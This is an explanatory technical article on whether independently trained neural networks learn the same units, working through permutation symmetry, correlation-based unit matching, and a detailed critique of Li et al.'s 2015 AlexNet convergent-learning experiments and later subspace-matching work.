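# Recurring units in independently trained vision networks, and what carried over to language models

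## What it means for two networks to learn the same unit

Convergent learning is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to arrive at similar internal representations. Li, Yosinski and colleagues, in *Convergent Learning* (2015), used the term both for networks whose individual features resemble one another and for networks in which small groups of features span similar spaces. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks work internally, more often speak of universality. It matters to them because if the same parts turn up in every network, explaining one network partly explains the next, and if not, they have to start again with each new model. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Zoom In* (2020), imagined a "periodic table of visual features" that would hold across models.

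The first evidence came from image classifiers, including the four versions of AlexNet that Li and colleagues compared in 2015. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues later studied language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons recur. Interpreting either result requires defining a unit and deciding when two units count as the same.

### Units and seeds

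A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds adjustable constants (biases) and usually passes the results through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A unit, or neuron, is one element of a layer, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input.

In a convolutional layer, the standard building block of image models, the unit is a filter, which is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and computes one activation at every position. All positions share the same weights, so it makes sense to count the filter and its whole map of outputs (a channel) as one unit. The first layer of AlexNet has 96 channels with 55 × 55 positions each, so it computes 290,400 activations per image but has only 96 units.

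Language models use a different architecture, the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector x for each of them. Part of every transformer block is a small two-step network, the MLP layer, which computes

W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here W_in and W_out are weight matrices, b_in and b_out are biases, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry. In GPT-2, σ is GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Neuron j is the j-th entry of the hidden layer. Row j of W_in determines which inputs activate it, and column j of W_out determines what it adds to the output when it is active. Each neuron has one activation per token. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons.

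A random number generator sets a network's initial weights before training, and the seed is the number that determines what the generator produces. Two networks that differ only in seed have the same architecture, data and objective but different initial weights. Gurnee and colleagues assume that this is the smallest change one can make, and therefore that the similarity between seeds gives a rough bound on what to expect when the data or architecture also change.

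Networks trained from different seeds usually perform about equally well, but they can do so with different solutions. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Different random starts led to six solutions in two families. Both families solve the task, but they compute different functions, and the pattern of which inputs produce similar hidden-unit activity in one family is nearly uncorrelated with the pattern in the other.

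### Why the units need matching

Unit 17 in one network has no special relation to unit 17 in another, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Take the MLP formula and let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders a list without changing its entries. Since σ acts on each entry separately, it makes no difference whether one reorders before or after applying it: σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). Now replace W_in with P W_in, b_in with P b_in, and W_out with W_out Pᵀ. The output becomes

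W_out Pᵀ P σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

and PᵀP cancels. The network has different weights and exactly the same behaviour. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey of such transformations, trace this one to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer with d units has d! equivalent orderings; for the 96 channels of AlexNet's first layer that is about 10¹⁵⁰. So a comparison of two networks has to begin with a search for each unit's counterpart.

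Besides reordering a network's units, one can change them in other ways without changing the function the network computes. With ReLU, one can triple a unit's incoming weights and bias and divide its outgoing weights by three, which only makes that unit's activations three times as large. One can also split a unit into two identical copies whose outgoing weights add up to the original's, or add a unit that computes anything but has outgoing weights of zero. Theiss and colleagues prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of function-preserving changes comes down to adding, duplicating and scaling units in this way. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore have nearly uncorrelated representations. Training may not produce such differences, however, and the same paper gives conditions under which a preference for small weights removes this freedom.

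The usual measure of similarity is Pearson correlation. One feeds the same inputs to both networks and records the activations u of a unit in one and v of a unit in the other. For convolutional units each combination of image and position supplies a pair of values; for language models each token does. The correlation is

ρ(u, v) = E[(u − μ_u)(v − μ_v)] / (s_u s_v)

where E is the average over all the inputs, μ is a unit's mean activation and s its standard deviation. A value of 1 means that v is u multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A value of 0 means that neither gives any linear information about the other. Dividing by the standard deviations makes the measure blind to scale, which is why Li and colleagues chose it, and which takes care of the rescaling that ReLU permits.

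Two units can correlate without detecting the same thing. Olah and colleagues give the example of detectors for fur texture and for dogs' bodies, which could correlate highly because dogs have fur, yet still differ in important ways.

### A worked example

Low correlations are also open to misreading. Suppose network A has two units with activations a and b, which are independent and have variance 1. Network B has two units as well:

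c = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2

Units c and d each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other, so network B's internal statistics are as orderly as network A's. The correlation between a and c is 1/√2, or about 0.71, as are the correlations between a and d and between b and c. The correlation between b and d is about −0.71. Units c and d therefore match a equally well, and neither is a copy of it.

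The two networks hold exactly the same information. We can compute the second network's units, c and d, without error from the first network's units, a and b, and we can also recover a and b from c and d: a = (c + d)/√2 and b = (c − d)/√2. If a and b are the perpendicular axes of a plane, c and d are another perpendicular pair in the same plane, turned by 45 degrees with one axis flipped. The networks therefore share a subspace, the set of all patterns that weighted sums of a and b can produce, but they do not share a single unit.

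If a unit in B is an even mix of n independent units in A, its correlation with each of them is 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three units, 0.5 for four and 0.1 for a hundred. A common cut-off in the literature is 0.5. Li and colleagues apply it to plain correlations, which allows even mixes of two or three units to pass. Gurnee and colleagues first subtract a baseline, which makes their test stricter.

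Two units can pass the correlation threshold even when most of the variance in one is unrelated to the other. Suppose a unit in network B equals 0.6 times unit a in network A, plus 0.1 times each of 64 other units, where all 65 are independent and have variance 1. The unit in B then has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with a, well above the threshold, although nearly two thirds of its variance comes from the other 64 units. Real units are not independent of one another, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much unrelated variance a given correlation allows.

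### When single units are special

Whether a network could use c and d in place of a and b depends on what the network does to them next. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) starts with a network without nonlinear functions, f(x) = W₂W₁x. The next layer can undo any rotation O of the hidden units, since W₂O⁻¹OW₁x is the same function. A single unit in such a network could stand for anything, so there would be little point in asking whether it recurs.

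A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately changes this. If two units have values 1 and −1 before ReLU, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Applying the mixing from the worked example first gives (0, 1.41), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Undoing the mixing then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotation does not cancel. Swapping the two units does cancel, because ReLU turns (−1, 1) into (0, 1) and swapping back gives (1, 0). The worked example is an idealisation, since a ReLU unit could never output the negative values that d takes.

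Brown and colleagues tested whether a layer's axes matter in a small image classifier with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. They applied a random rotation to a layer just before its nonlinearity, froze it and retrained everything after it, then did the same with the next layer. Even after retraining, accuracy fell about as far as it did with frozen layers of random weights. So an arbitrary rotation of a trained layer is not as good as the original. This does not mean that only one set of axes is good, and they found no common set when they compared networks trained from different seeds.

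*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a set of axes a privileged basis if part of the architecture, such as an activation function, makes those axes special. Convolutional units and the neurons in transformer MLP layers both form privileged bases. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with single units, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

The transformer's residual stream, the vector from which every attention and MLP layer takes its input and to which it adds its output, has no such built-in axes. The layers interact with the stream through weight matrices, so one can rotate the stream and counter-rotate those matrices. With RMSNorm, a common way of normalising the vector by its overall size, this leaves the model's function exactly the same; *ARO* (2026) contains the derivation. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, a preprint on models the size of the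 smallest GPT-2, Oskin (2026) reports that two models from different seeds held their concepts in sets of directions about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions would be, even after he had aligned the models by their outputs.

A feature that points in a random direction in a stream of d dimensions should put roughly 1/√d of its size on each coordinate, as in the worked example. But when Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, they found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, with extreme values. They ruled out the normalisation step and thought rounding error was an unlikely cause. They tentatively suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the given axes as special. A later experiment on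 a much smaller model, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, because the effect disappeared when plain gradient descent replaced Adam. Training can thus privilege axes that the architecture leaves free. MLP neurons are still the natural counterpart to the units of image models, because the architecture itself singles out their axes.

### Features that do not fit into units

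Many units are hard to describe simply. Some are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that, according to Olah and colleagues, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a unit that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no pure car detector and instead spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together. Two networks could both represent cars this way but use different units, so a search for matching units would miss the shared feature.

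### Three claims about what recurs

There are, then, three claims that tend to go by the same name.

Two networks learn the same unit when a single unit in one activates on the same inputs as a single unit in the other. A high correlation between the two units' activations is evidence of this, subject to the arithmetic above.

A weaker claim is that the networks share a subspace, meaning that a group of units in one network spans the same space as a group in the other, so weighted sums of one group reproduce the other. Shared units imply a shared subspace, but networks can share a subspace without sharing units, as a, b, c and d show. Evidence for a shared subspace has to come from predicting units in one network from groups of units in the other, because pairwise correlations can't distinguish a rotated space from an unrelated one when each unit mixes many units from the other network.

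Two networks share a feature if both represent the same thing, such as curves or the fronts of cars, whether in a single unit or in a direction across many units. Two layers could share many features and still span different spaces, because each also represents things that the other lacks. A good linear fit between two layers does not by itself show which directions in them are meaningful. Showing that networks share a feature requires establishing what a unit or direction detects in one network, then finding a detector for the same thing in others.

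Whether two networks have learned the same unit depends heavily on how a feature is defined. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. They prefer the last and concede that it is slightly circular. The circularity is a problem for studying recurrence, because a property that large networks did not reliably learn would not count as a feature. A fair test needs to define a feature more loosely, as any property of the input that a network represents, so that whether a second network also represents it remains an open question.

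## Matching AlexNet units across random seeds, 2015

AlexNet is an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, followed by three fully connected layers. Li and colleagues trained a version of it four times from different seeds and tried to match the units of one copy with those of another. They first paired single units, then tried to predict one unit from a few, and then matched groups of units.

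### The four networks

The training data came from the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The four networks gave the correct class the highest score for 58.65, 58.73, 58.79 and 58.84% of the validation images, compared with 59.3% for the original AlexNet. The four accuracies are so close that differences between the networks' units are unlikely to mean that one network had learned more than another.

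The original AlexNet was split between two graphics processors, so units in conv2, conv4 and conv5 received input from only half of the previous layer. Li and colleagues restored the missing connections. Otherwise, the split could have produced groups of units that were hard to tell apart from groups that arise in training.

They then ran the 50,000 validation images, which the networks had not trained on, through each network and computed the Pearson correlation between units. Each correlation uses about 150 million pairs of values in conv1 and about 8 million in conv3, conv4 or conv5, so sampling error is a minor concern. The conv1 correlations form a 96 × 96 table, with a row for each unit in the first network (Net1) and a column for each unit in the second (Net2).

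This design limits the results in two ways. Li and colleagues compared each layer only with the same layer of the other network, so a feature that one network learns in conv3 and the other in conv4 would count as unmatched in both. They also trained four networks but reported matching results only for Net1 and Net2, one of six possible pairs, so we can't tell how much the figures would vary between pairs. Later studies often had similar limits. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* describes them as typically comparing a handful of models on one dataset, with one measure and at a single point in training.

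### Pairing single units

Suppose that a layer has three units in each of two networks, A and B, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **A2** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **A3** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The simplest approach is to take the largest value in each row. A1 pairs with B1 at 0.9, A2 also pairs with B1 at 0.8, and A3 pairs with B3 at 0.7. The average correlation is 0.8. Li and colleagues call this semi-matching, a term from graph theory. Several units in A may share a partner, and some units in B may have none, like B2 here.

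One-to-one matching, or simply matching, gives each unit its own partner and chooses the pairs that maximize the sum of their correlations. Of the six ways to match three units, the best pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a sum of 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.9 and an average of 0.63. A2's correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.3 because B1 is already paired with A1. Pairing A2 with B1 instead would leave A1 with a correlation of 0.2 and lower the sum to 1.7.

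Since matching must satisfy an extra condition, its sum cannot exceed that of semi-matching. It is also harder to compute, because a layer with 96 units has 96! possible assignments. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, explain why a computer can still find the best one quickly. If each unit can be split among several partners, with the fractions in every row and column adding up to 1, the total to maximise is a linear function of the fractions. At least one best solution then lies at a corner of the set of allowed values, and by a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, the corners are exactly the assignments in which no unit is split. Standard linear programming can therefore find the best assignment.

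The result of semi-matching depends on which network one starts from. Starting from A in the example, all three units have a partner with a correlation above 0.5. Starting from B, the best correlations are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7, so only two units do. Khosla and Williams point out that semi-matching also makes a wide layer look similar to everything. They construct two three-unit networks whose semi-matching score with each other is 0, and a six-unit network that has a perfect partner for every unit in both, so each small network scores 1 with the large one. This does not distort the comparison of Net1 with Net2, whose layers have equal widths, but it matters when one compares the scores of different layers. Conv3 and conv4 have 384 units each and conv1 has only 96, so a unit in conv3 or conv4 has four times as many chances of a good match.

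Researchers still use both methods. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, lists them together as "Correlation Match". *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses semi-matching, but chooses partners on one set of inputs and measures their correlations on a second, so that a chance resemblance in the first set can't inflate the score. Li and colleagues used the same images for both steps, which probably made little difference because they had millions of values per unit.

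### How many units have a counterpart

In conv1, the semi-matching correlations decline steadily from close to 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst unit. Conv2 to conv5 have the same wide spread. Li and colleagues illustrated the best conv1 pairs with the image patches that activate each unit most, and the two units in each pair clearly respond to the same patterns.

Li and colleagues then counted the Net1 units that had no counterpart in Net2 with a correlation above 0.5. The last column of the table gives the approximate number of units that did have one, calculated from their percentages.

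| Layer | Units | No counterpart above 0.5 | Units with a counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 80 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 161 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 142 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 31 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 64 |

Across the five layers, about 480 of 1,376 units (35%) have a counterpart. The share falls steeply from conv1 to conv4. Layer width can't explain the drop, because conv3 and conv4 have more candidates, which should have made high correlations more common there.

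Li and colleagues do not make it entirely clear which assignment these percentages describe. They present them as the share of units without a one-to-one match, but take them from plots that contain both assignments. If they counted semi-matching correlations, the 17% in conv1 have no partner with a correlation above 0.5 anywhere in the layer. If they counted matching correlations, some of the 17% may have a good partner that is already matched to another unit. The two methods give the same partner for most conv1 units anyway, particularly where the correlation is high.

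Where the methods disagree, matching often gives a much lower correlation. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may have different numbers of units for the same thing. If one network had six units for human faces and the other had five, matching would pair one of the six with an almost unrelated unit, as happens to A2 in the example. They did not test this hypothesis with the matching data.

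The paper's description of conv5 is hard to reconcile with its numbers. It reports that the average correlation is highest in conv1 and conv5 and lower in between, which suggests that the networks diverge in the middle layers and converge again near the end. But it also describes conv1 and conv2 as more convergent than conv3, conv4 and conv5, and the percentages support this second account. In conv5, 75% of units are unmatched, a larger share than in any layer except conv4. The first account could still be true, because an average and a share above a cut-off can rank layers differently. However, if three quarters of conv5 units have correlations of 0.5 or less, the layer's average can't exceed 0.625, even if all the other units have perfect matches. For that average to be higher than conv2's, most of the 63% of conv2 units above 0.5 would have to be only just above it. The safest conclusion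 is that conv4 has the fewest matched units, and that conv5 has more than conv4 but fewer than the earlier layers.

A cut-off of 0.5 also needs a baseline for comparison. Photographs have a lot of regular structure, so two units can correlate because both respond to brightness, or because the patterns they respond to most tend to occur together. Even the worst-matched conv1 unit reaches about 0.3. Li and colleagues did not measure correlations for untrained networks or randomly mixed units, though Gurnee and colleagues later subtracted a baseline from randomly mixed units in language models. In conv1 the lack of a baseline is unlikely to mislead, because the best pairs are so close to 1 and the units are easy to recognise. Many are edge filters, and when Khosla and Williams mixed an AlexNet's first-layer filters by a random rotation, the edges almost disappeared. A baseline would have been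 more useful in the deeper layers, where fewer units pass the cut-off.

### A check with mutual information

Correlation detects only linear relationships. If u is equally likely to be positive or negative and v is its absolute value, then u determines v completely and yet their correlation is zero. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much the value of one variable reveals about the other:

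I(u; v) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values a and b. p(a, b) is the probability that u equals a while v equals b, and p(a) and p(b) are the probabilities of each value separately. If the two units are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a)p(b), so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero.

Activations are continuous, so Li and colleagues sorted 60,000 sampled values into bins that each held 5% of a unit's activations. They added a separate bin for values at or near zero, since ReLU produces many of them. Seven of the eight best conv1 pairs stayed the same. Li and colleagues concluded that correlation was an adequate measure.

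The mutual information check is convincing for the best pairs, but these were unlikely to change. Two units with a correlation near 1 almost determine each other, so they also have high mutual information. The check would matter more for units that correlation leaves without a partner, since they could still be related nonlinearly. For these, Li and colleagues report only that the results look qualitatively the same, with pictures of the best and worst units in conv1 and conv2. They do not give new percentages, so the 92% in conv4 is based on correlation alone.

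### Predicting one unit from a few

A unit may lack a counterpart because the other network does not represent its feature, or because it spreads that feature over several units. For example, a unit that is an even mix of five independent units in the other network would count as unmatched, although the five together predict it exactly.

To separate the two cases, Li and colleagues trained what they call a mapping layer, which predicts every unit in one network as a weighted sum of the units in the same layer of the other. At each position in the image it computes ŷ = Wx, where x holds the activations of the first network and W is a square matrix of weights. One-to-one matching is the special case in which W is a permutation matrix. Training minimises

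‖y − Wx‖² + λ Σ |W_ij|

where the first term, the squared prediction error, is averaged over the data. The second term is an L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of every weight, and λ sets its strength. Statisticians call this kind of regression the LASSO.

The penalty matters because it drives some weights to exactly zero. Suppose a single predictor x and a target y both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation ρ is positive. The average squared error of the prediction wx is 1 − 2wρ + w². Adding λ|w| and minimising gives w = ρ − λ/2 when ρ is larger than λ/2, and w = 0 otherwise, so a predictor too weakly correlated with the target drops out. Penalising the square of the weight would instead give w = ρ/(1 + λ), which shrinks the weight without making it zero. With many predictors the formula is more complicated, because each weight depends on how much that predictor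 adds to the others, but a strong penalty still leaves each unit with only a few predictors.

Li and colleagues rescaled all units to equal variance beforehand, so that the most active ones would not dominate the error. After 4,500 training steps the average prediction errors were as follows (they also tried penalties of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻²):

| Layer | No penalty | λ = 10⁻⁴ | λ = 10⁻³ | λ = 10⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
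| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

In conv1, a penalty of 10⁻³ set most of the weights to zero but hardly raised the error. A somewhat stronger penalty of 10^−2.6 left an average of 4.7 predictors per unit and raised the error to 0.235. In conv2, a penalty of 10⁻³ left 2.5 predictors per unit. Li and colleagues show two units in Net2 that can each be predicted from only three units in Net1.

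Li and colleagues read this as evidence about whether networks use a local code, in which single units stand for single things, or a distributed one, in which only the joint pattern over many units has a meaning. Units with a close counterpart in another network suggest a local code. Units that can be predicted well from a few units in another network suggest what they call a slightly distributed code. If the code were fully distributed, accurate prediction would need almost all the weights. They conclude that the first two layers mix local and slightly distributed codes.

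The mapping layer's errors can be judged against the error from predicting only each unit's mean. With the scaling that Li and colleagues describe, that squared error would be 1 per image, but Caffe, the software they used, halves squared errors in its standard loss, which would make it 0.5. The last column of the table fits that figure, since the heaviest penalty removes nearly all the weights and the errors there lie between 0.477 and 0.517. If 0.5 is the right baseline, the unpenalised mapping layer leaves about a third of the variance unexplained in conv1 and about three quarters in conv2. The sparse version for conv2, with 2.5 predictors per unit, leaves nearly 80% unexplained, so a few units predict a conv2 unit almost as well as all 256 do, though both predict it poorly.

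Li and colleagues also do not report how well the single best predictor would do on its own, so we can't tell how much the second, third and fourth predictors add. That amount would distinguish a slightly distributed code from a local code with imperfect copies.

In conv3, conv4 and conv5 the mapping layer performed poorly even without a penalty. Li and colleagues write that they do not fully understand why, but suggest that the representations may be unique to each network or that training may have found a poor mapping. The reported errors give some support to the second explanation. On the data used for fitting, no penalised mapping can have a smaller prediction error than the best unpenalised one, because the penalty only restricts the choice of weights. Yet in all five layers the error is lower with λ = 10⁻⁴ than with no penalty. Either the unpenalised mapping layers had not finished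 training after 4,500 steps, or they had overfitted the training data and the error was measured on different data. In both cases a linear mapping could do better in the deeper layers than the reported errors suggest, so those errors are weak evidence that the layers differ between networks.

### From the mapping layer to groups

The mapping layer predicts one unit at a time. To find groups that correspond to each other, Li and colleagues arranged the conv1 weights in a larger matrix

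B = [ I, W ; Wᵀ, I ]

whose rows and columns stand for all 192 units, 96 from each network. I is the identity matrix. They looked for the largest entry off the diagonal, joined the two units it connects into a cluster, and repeated the search, using the average weight whenever a cluster was involved. After 191 merges everything is in one tree, and its lower branches are candidates for small shared subspaces. Two of the branches they display contain four units from each network.

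Most of the smallest clusters contain one unit from Net1 and one from Net2, but the construction makes this almost unavoidable. Within each network, B is zero off the diagonal, so two units from the same network can't form the first pair as long as a positive weight to the other network is available. The informative part of the tree is the size of the weights inside the bigger clusters.

Another difficulty is that the lower left block is the transpose of W, not a separately trained mapping from Net2 back to Net1. The transpose is exactly the reverse mapping for a pure rotation of uncorrelated units with equal variances, like units a, b, c and d in the earlier worked example. But units in a real layer correlate with one another, so the two can differ. The tree therefore depends on predictions in one direction, whereas two groups share a subspace only if each predicts the other. Li and colleagues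 acknowledge that one could use trained mappings in both directions instead.

### Clustering units by their correlations

In their supplement, Li and colleagues describe another way to match groups, which needs no mapping layer. They placed all the correlations for a layer, within and between the two networks, in one matrix:

C = [ corr(X, X), corr(X, Y) ; corr(X, Y)ᵀ, corr(Y, Y) ]

X and Y are the activations of the two networks. For conv2, which has 256 units in each network, C is a 512 × 512 matrix. One can view C as a graph with a point for every unit and a line between any two units whose correlation exceeds a threshold, which was 0.2 in the conv2 example. Groups of strongly correlated units, whichever network they belong to, form densely connected regions.

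Spectral clustering finds these regions with linear algebra. Let w_ij be the weight of the line between units i and j, and let the degree d_i be the sum of all the weights at unit i. With D the diagonal matrix of degrees and M the matrix of the remaining weights, the Laplacian is L = D − M. von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, derives the property that makes it useful. For any list of numbers f, one per unit,

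fᵀLf = ½ Σ w_ij (f_i − f_j)²

The sum is small when strongly connected units have similar values of f. If the graph falls into separate pieces, any f that is constant on each piece makes the sum zero. The number of zero eigenvalues of L therefore equals the number of pieces, and their eigenvectors identify which units belong to each piece.

The example with three units in each network illustrates the steps. Use a threshold of 0.5, and suppose that A1 and A2 correlate at 0.7 with each other while no other two units within a network pass the threshold. The remaining lines are A1–B1 (0.9), A2–B1 (0.8), A1–A2 (0.7) and A3–B3 (0.7). For A1, A2 and B1, in that order, the Laplacian is

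| | A1 | A2 | B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 1.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| **A2** | −0.7 | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| **B1** | −0.9 | −0.8 | 1.7 |

Every row sums to zero, so the vector (1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. The pair A3 and B3 gives a second zero eigenvalue, and B2, which has no lines, gives a third. The resulting groups are two units from A with one from B, the one-to-one pair A3 and B3, and B2 alone. One-to-one matching would have had to pair A2 with B2.

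In a real layer the pieces are not completely separate, so the small eigenvalues are only close to zero. The method takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and represents each unit by its k entries in them. This places units from the same piece near one another, and k-means then divides them into clusters by assigning each unit to the nearest of k centres. Von Luxburg's derivation requires non-negative weights, which a positive threshold ensures. Li and colleagues chose 40 clusters for conv1 and 100 for each of the other layers, then split the largest clusters further.

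In conv1 this grouped units from both networks into clusters of edge filters with the same orientation and clusters of colour blobs. In conv2 one cluster contains four units from Net1 (89, 90, 134 and 226) and three from Net2 (2, 39 and 83) that respond to green objects. Another contains three units from each network that respond to red and magenta objects. When Li and colleagues compared matching with semi-matching, they suspected that the networks devote different numbers of units to similar patterns, and the green cluster is an example.

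Some clusters contain units from only one network. After the additional splitting there were 43 clusters in conv1, 113 in conv2, 130 in conv3, 155 in conv4 and 131 in conv5. For the last three layers, Li and colleagues plotted only the first 100 clusters, to leave out a tail in which the similarity between the networks is zero. This omits 30 clusters in conv3, 55 in conv4 and 31 in conv5. Conv4, which has the most omitted clusters, is also the layer where single units had the fewest counterparts.

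### Shared subspaces with different basis vectors

Li and colleagues claim, among other conclusions, that units learn to span low-dimensional subspaces shared by several networks, but that the basis vectors, meaning the individual units, differ. They had already made this claim in the abstract of a shorter 2015 workshop version, which describes matching and spectral clustering but no mapping layer. They published the full paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2016. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) still summarises their work as evidence for similar individual features and for shared subspaces with non-identical bases.

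The unqualified claim goes further than the experiments. The sparse predictions are for conv1 and conv2, which contain about a quarter of the convolutional units. Li and colleagues considered it difficult to draw strong conclusions from the mapping layer for conv3, conv4 and conv5, and the clusters they describe in detail also come from conv1 and conv2.

The clusters contain units that correlate with one another, which does not show that two groups span the same space. Four units and three units can span the same space only if one of the four is a weighted sum of the other three, and nobody checked this for the green-object units. The seven units may well respond to overlapping but different shades and shapes. The clustering would also miss two groups that do span the same space if each unit in one mixed many units in the other. A proper test would predict each group from the other on new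 images, and later studies came closer to doing this.

The second half of the claim, that the basis vectors differ, doesn't suit conv1 very well either. More than 80% of its units have a counterpart above 0.5, and the best pairs are nearly identical, so the two networks share many basis vectors. The claim better fits the remaining units, which need several predictors. A more accurate description of conv1 would be a large set of shared units plus some small groups in which the networks seem to divide up similar patterns differently.

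Li and colleagues also conclude that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes. The first claim holds up well, at least for the pair they examined. On the second, they describe units without a counterpart as rare, but comparing only Net1 and Net2 can't show whether one network in twenty learns such a feature or one in two. Their other two networks could have helped answer this.

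### Average activations

Li and colleagues used all four networks for one comparison. They computed each unit's average activation over the validation images and sorted the units in each layer from most to least active. Within a layer, the highest averages are one or two orders of magnitude above the lowest, but the sorted curves of the four networks lie close together. In their conclusions, they describe this as convergence "to an almost identical distribution".

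Their supplement makes a more cautious claim of rough correspondence, with clear exceptions among the most active units. The highest average activation ranges from 98 to 130 across the four networks in conv1, and from 49 to about 120 in conv2. The most active units also differ in what they respond to. In Net1, the top two conv1 filters respond to uniform patches of black and of light blue, but neither Net2 nor Net3 has a filter of that kind in its top eight. The most active edge filter is horizontal in Net1 and Net4 and vertical in Net2 and Net3.

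The similarity of the curves may come more from the photographs than from the units. In natural images, patterns that change slowly across the picture carry more energy than fine detail, so the coarse filters in conv1 have much higher averages than the fine ones. Any set of filters ranging from coarse to fine would produce a similar curve, whether or not the individual filters recurred.

Two units can detect the same thing and still differ in average activation, because ReLU permits rescaling. The penalty on large weights during training applied equally to all filters, but it did not completely even out such differences. The most active conv2 unit in Net1 responds to horizontal lines and has an average activation of 121.8, while similar units in Net2 and Net4 average 27.2 and 26.9. Because correlation ignores scale, two such units could still count as a near-perfect match.

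## Whether the units recur or only the spaces they span, 2018 to 2026

Li and colleagues concluded that separately trained networks share small subspaces but span them with different units. Later researchers tested this more directly. Some tried to predict groups of units in each network from groups in the other, and others checked whether single units match across networks better than random axes in the same space. Their results look contradictory. One study found almost no shared subspaces in most layers, while others found that even single units correspond more closely than expected by chance.

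### Exact and approximate subspace matches

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, strictly defined what it means for two networks to share a subspace. Both networks receive the same inputs, and each unit's activations on those inputs form a vector. A group of units X in one network and a group Y in the other are an exact match if their vectors span the same subspace. Spans are a natural choice because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums, so it could receive the same sums from Y as from X.

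Trained networks are unlikely to meet this condition exactly, so there is also an approximate version with a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. Every unit x in X must satisfy

dist(z_x, span(Y)) ≤ ε |z_x|

and every unit in Y must satisfy the same condition with respect to X. The distance is the length of the part of z_x that no weighted sum of Y's vectors can reproduce. Squaring both sides shows that Y must account for at least 1 − ε² of the unit's sum of squares, which is 75% when ε is 0.5.

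Adding units to a group never shrinks its span, so the union of two matches is also a match. Every pair of layers therefore has one largest match that contains all the others. To find it, Wang and colleagues start with all the units in both layers, delete any unit that the other network's remaining units cannot reproduce within the tolerance, and repeat until there are none left to delete. The similarity of the two layers is the share of their units that remain.

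The largest match may consist of many small ones. Wang and colleagues call a match simple if it is not a union of smaller matches, and prove that every match is a union of simple ones. In the earlier example, units a and b together match c and d exactly, and this match is simple because neither a nor b is a multiple of c or d. If a layer's simple matches were mostly one-to-one, its units would recur across networks. If the simple matches were all large, the networks would share a space without sharing units.

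Wang and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet convolutional classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each experiment, they trained five networks from different seeds and averaged the similarity over all pairs. Similarity was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in the deep networks, with little variation between pairs. It was higher in layers near the input and sometimes near the output, but even those layers had very few small simple matches.

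They don't regard the two exceptions as signs of convergent learning. Accurate networks have to agree on their outputs, so their last layers must be similar, and this similarity was missing in a VGG16 network with relatively low accuracy on ImageNet. Near the input, each filter has too few weights to differ much. VGG16's first layer has 64 filters with 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights each. Before ReLU, all 64 units are weighted sums of the same 27 pixel values, apart from their biases, so two such layers would normally span the same space even without training.

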